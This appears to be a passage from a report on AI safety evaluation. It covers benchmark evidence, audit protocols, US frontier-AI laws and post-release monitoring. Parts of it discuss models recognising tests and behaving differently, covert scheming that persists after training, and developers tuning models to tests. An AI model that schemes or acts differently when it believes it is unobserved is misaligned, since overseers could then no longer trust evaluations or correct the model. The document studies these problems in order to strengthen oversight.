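| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | A known kind of harmful request, at low cost | Kinds of harm or prompt unlike the examples |
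| Before-and-after comparison | Both models' weights, activations or output scores | Unexpected effects of fine-tuning | Flaws already in the original model; deliberate hiding |
| Further training | Weights, or a fine-tuning service, and a control model | Behaviour that training suppressed but did not remove | Behaviour that the chosen examples do not revive |
| Formal certificate | The full system and an exact definition of the property | Any violation within the defined set of inputs | Inputs outside the set; harms that the definition omits |

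## Deciding what a passed test allows one to claim

Tuning to a test weakens the evidence from a pass because it lets more unsafe models through. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability. A reader starts with some odds that the model is safe and updates them after the result:

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unsafe})}$$

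The numbers in this example are invented. A model counts as safe if it gives harmful answers to fewer than one in 10,000 harmful requests. A safe model passes the test with probability 0.98, and an unsafe model that nobody has tuned to the test passes with probability 0.20. The ratio of these probabilities is 4.9, so a reader who began with even odds should put the probability of safety at about 83% after a pass. But if the developer has tuned the model to the test, an unsafe model might pass with probability 0.95. The ratio is then about 1.03, and the same reader should raise the probability of safety from 50% to only about 51%.

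Readers often don't know whether a developer has tuned to a test, so they have to average over the possibilities:

| Share of unsafe models tuned to the test | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Probability of safety after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 | 83% |
| Half | 0.575 | 63% |
| All | 0.95 | 51% |

The chance that an unsafe model passes is the hardest of these numbers to find. A tester can estimate it roughly by running the benchmark on models with planted flaws, although planted flaws may be easier to catch than natural ones.

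### When a second test adds little

Suppose 100 safe models and 100 unsafe, untuned models take the same test. On average, 98 safe and 20 unsafe models pass. If a second test has the same pass rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, about 96 safe and 4 unsafe models pass both. The probability that a model with two passes is safe rises to 96%.

Suppose that both tests contain only blunt requests in English, and that most of the 20 unsafe models passed the first test because they fail only on indirect wording. They will probably pass the second test for the same reason. If 18 of the 20 do, the probability that a model that passed both tests is safe is 84%, one point higher than after the first test.

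HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores are closely correlated, so passing both may be little more evidence of safety than passing one. A tester choosing a second benchmark should pick one that would catch the unsafe models that could have passed the first.

### Restricting a claim when test and use may differ

Even varied tests can all mislead in the same way if the model recognises them as tests. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose restricting safety claims to allow for this. They define the Evaluation Differential as

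$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

where $P_T$ is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like conditions and $P_D$ is how often it occurs in conditions like real use. For a harmful behaviour, a negative value means that the test understates the risk.

They also prove that an average score cannot reveal the gap between a model's rates of misbehaviour in test-like settings and in real use. If one model misbehaves in every test-like setting and never in real use, and another misbehaves half the time in both, a score that weights the two settings equally is 50% for each model. The gap, however, is 100 points for the first and zero for the second. Adding more prompts of the same kind therefore narrows the interval around the score but provides no information about the gap.

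How much of a claim survives depends on what kind of claim it is:

| Kind of claim | Example | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | The model can write working malware | The claim, for the conditions of the test |
| Upper bound | The model fails no more often in use than in the test | The claim, if there is evidence that the test makes failure more likely |
| Prevalence | The model fails on 2% of requests in use | A range, or a limit on one side if the direction of the gap is known |
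| Threshold | The model fails on fewer than 10% of requests in use | Nothing about real use, if the gap is large enough to push the rate past the threshold |

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the last row with a model that schemes in 5% of test runs. Its developer claims that it schemes at most 10% of the time in use. If other evidence puts the Evaluation Differential at −20 points, the rate in use is 25%, and the developer has to withdraw the claim. If nobody can estimate the differential, perhaps because the task exists only as a test, the claim counts as undetermined and the developer should treat it as weakened.

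### The audit protocol

The paper's audit protocol, TRACE, applies these rules in five steps:

1. The auditor quotes the original claim and records its kind, the behaviour, the scoring rule, the model version and the intended use.
2. The auditor builds test-like and realistic conditions for the same tasks. People who do not know which is which try to tell them apart, and the auditor lists the cues that give the test away. If the auditor cannot build a defensible realistic version, the gap stays undetermined.
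3. The auditor gathers signs that the model recognises the test, from its behaviour, its written reasoning and, with enough access, its activations.
4. The auditor runs the tasks in both conditions on the same model version and estimates the gap with an interval. Removing the cues one at a time shows which of them matter.
5. The auditor publishes the original claim beside the restricted one, with the reason for the change.

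Vishwarupe and colleagues applied the protocol to published work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme. The training reduced covert behaviour in tests, but it also made the models more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour increased. The results therefore support only the claim that training reduced covert behaviour under the reported test conditions. Nobody ran the same tasks in realistic conditions, so it is still unknown whether the training also reduced covert behaviour in real use.

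The protocol has no track record yet. Its three case studies all rely on public reports, and the researchers say the most urgent next step is a full audit with a frontier developer. The protocol's fourth step is the hardest because it needs conditions that the model takes for real use. Deployment simulation is probably the best available approximation of those conditions, at least for chat.

Whether a model behaves worse in tests or in use also needs evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider deception and other behaviour that a model might hide the most likely to be worse in use. That is a sensible default, but AISI's hacking exercises suggest that some models may behave worse when they believe their surroundings aren't real.

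If the developer alone chooses the realistic conditions, it could pick ones in which the model does well. The paper warns that this would turn the audit into "compliance theatre" and recommends that independent auditors be able to contest the choice.

### Rewriting "the model is safe"

A bounded claim states the conditions that produced the result. Suppose the supplier of a bank's chat assistant says that its model is safe. With invented details, the supplier could replace that claim with this one:

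| Part of the claim | Bounded version |
| --- | --- |
| Version | Release 4.2, tested on 1 December 2026 with default settings |
| Filters | The supplier's request and answer filters, both on |
| Prompts | 400 plainly worded requests for help with fraud, one answer each, kept from everyone who trained or selected the model |
| Languages | 200 prompts in English and 200 in Portuguese, written by native speakers |
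| Grader | A language model that missed 5 of 100 unsafe answers in a hand-checked sample |
| Result and interval | No harmful answers found; with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.8% on such requests, or below 1.6% in Portuguese alone |
| Exclusions | Indirect wording, long conversations, use of tools, attackers who adapt, and the model without its filters |

The interval is the zero-failure bound for independent prompts, adjusted for failures the grader missed. It is wider for Portuguese because only half the prompts were in that language.

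The bank can now see that the claim doesn't cover an assistant with access to customer accounts, and can ask for a test that does. It can also see that the supplier hasn't checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested, so the 0.8% applies only to test conditions.

A developer could also exploit this format by narrowing a claim until it is true but useless, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call "restricted-claim shopping". Publishing the original claim alongside the restricted one makes the narrowing easier to notice for people who read both.

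### What the law requires

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws that cover some of these claims. All three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text of California's law is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy. The other two texts are the New York Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. The Illinois details below come from the version the Senate passed, and some may differ in the signed law.

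The table compares these laws with the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six AI companies signed in September 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Enacted September 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Voluntary |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Companies announce a roadmap for safety controls by 31 December 2026 |
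| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | Companies hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | None among the dated commitments |
| Particular tests | None | None | None | None among the dated commitments |

Under all three state laws, developers must disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can choose the tests themselves. The California bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting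 in 2030.

Illinois is the first state to require audits. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, an analysis of the signed law, describes the annual review as a compliance audit. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit and still release an unsafe model.

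The accord leaves even more to the companies. *Self-policing, internal checks* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that they put their own safety controls in place and submit them to internal and external review. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A separate federal process for reviewing frontier models is harder to assess. In September 2026, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the framework behind it.

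A good reason not to write particular prompts into law is that developers would tune their models to them. But if each developer picks its own tests, readers can't easily compare the results. Legislators could require developers to report the grader's error rates, an uncertainty interval for the score, and a result on held-out prompts, without naming any prompts in the law.

Most of what a refusal benchmark measures also falls outside these laws. They focus on catastrophic risk, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with certain weapons, carries out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Harassment, ordinary fraud and copyright violations would rarely qualify. Even the Claude intrusions of 2026 probably would not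 have counted as reportable incidents, because Anthropic described no deaths, injuries or damage on that scale.

All three laws forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. In New York, the fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer with only a benchmark score would therefore take less legal risk by making a bounded claim than by stating that its model poses no catastrophic risk.

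### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers the real product and its users, including attackers who study the new model. It can also reveal failures too rare to appear in any test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles 100 million conversations a day and the model fails badly in one of every 10 million. A monitor that catches half of these failures will find about five a day.

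As with probes for rare harms, most flags will be false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, only one flag in 2,000 will be genuine, so the developer needs a second, stricter check to filter the flags before people review those that remain. Reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate what the monitor misses.

Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, which is too late if the model has helped someone build a weapon. A developer also can't monitor people who run downloaded weights on their own machines. If the monitor uses the same grader as the pre-release test, it will repeat that grader's mistakes, so reports from users and outside researchers are a useful independent check.

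Some findings should make a developer reopen its claim:

- The developer changes the model, its filters, its system prompt or its tools.
- Failures of the kind that the claim covers turn out to be more common than its bound allows.
- Reviewers discover that the grader missed more unsafe answers than the claim assumed.
- Someone finds test items in the training data, or learns that the developer used the test to choose which version to release.
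- New evidence suggests that the model recognised the test and behaved differently because of it.
- Customers begin to use the product in a way that the claim excludes.

A single failure does not disprove a bound on the failure rate. If the bank's supplier checked 1,000 real requests of the kind it had tested and found one harmful answer, its claim of a failure rate below 0.8% could still be true. Twenty harmful answers would give a rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%, and the supplier would have to withdraw the claim. A very severe failure should prompt a review even if the rate stays within the bound, because the bound covers only how often the model fails.

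### Why public benchmarks are still worth running

Despite these limits, developers should keep using public benchmarks alongside private tests and monitoring, partly because public benchmarks are cheap. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, generating 400 answers of 512 tokens costs about $2, plus the cost of grading. A university group or a small buyer can afford that, but not an automated search for jailbreaks on the scale of OpenAI's.

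Public prompts also let anyone run the same test on several models with the same grader and settings. Private tests rarely allow this, because each developer has its own. The comparison is only as reliable as the shared set-up, as the conflicting versions of HarmBench show, but outsiders can at least find out what it was.

Outsiders can check the test itself too. Golchin and Wetter could count the near-duplicates in AdvBench only because its prompts were public.

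A company can use an old benchmark internally to catch regressions, which are faults that a new version introduces. Suppose a model passes all 400 prompts and its successor fails on 12. The failure rate has risen by 3 percentage points, with an interval from about 1.3 to 4.7. Even if the original score was inflated, the developer knows that something has changed and which prompts to examine.

The usual objection is that companies will advertise high scores on tests that nearly every model passes. This is a real problem, and buyers should give such scores little weight. Failing a test like this is much more informative than passing it. In the Bayesian example, a failure would lower the probability that an untuned model is safe from 50% to about 2%. If tuning let 95% of unsafe models pass, a failure would still lower the probability to about 29%, while a pass would raise it by only one percentage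 point.
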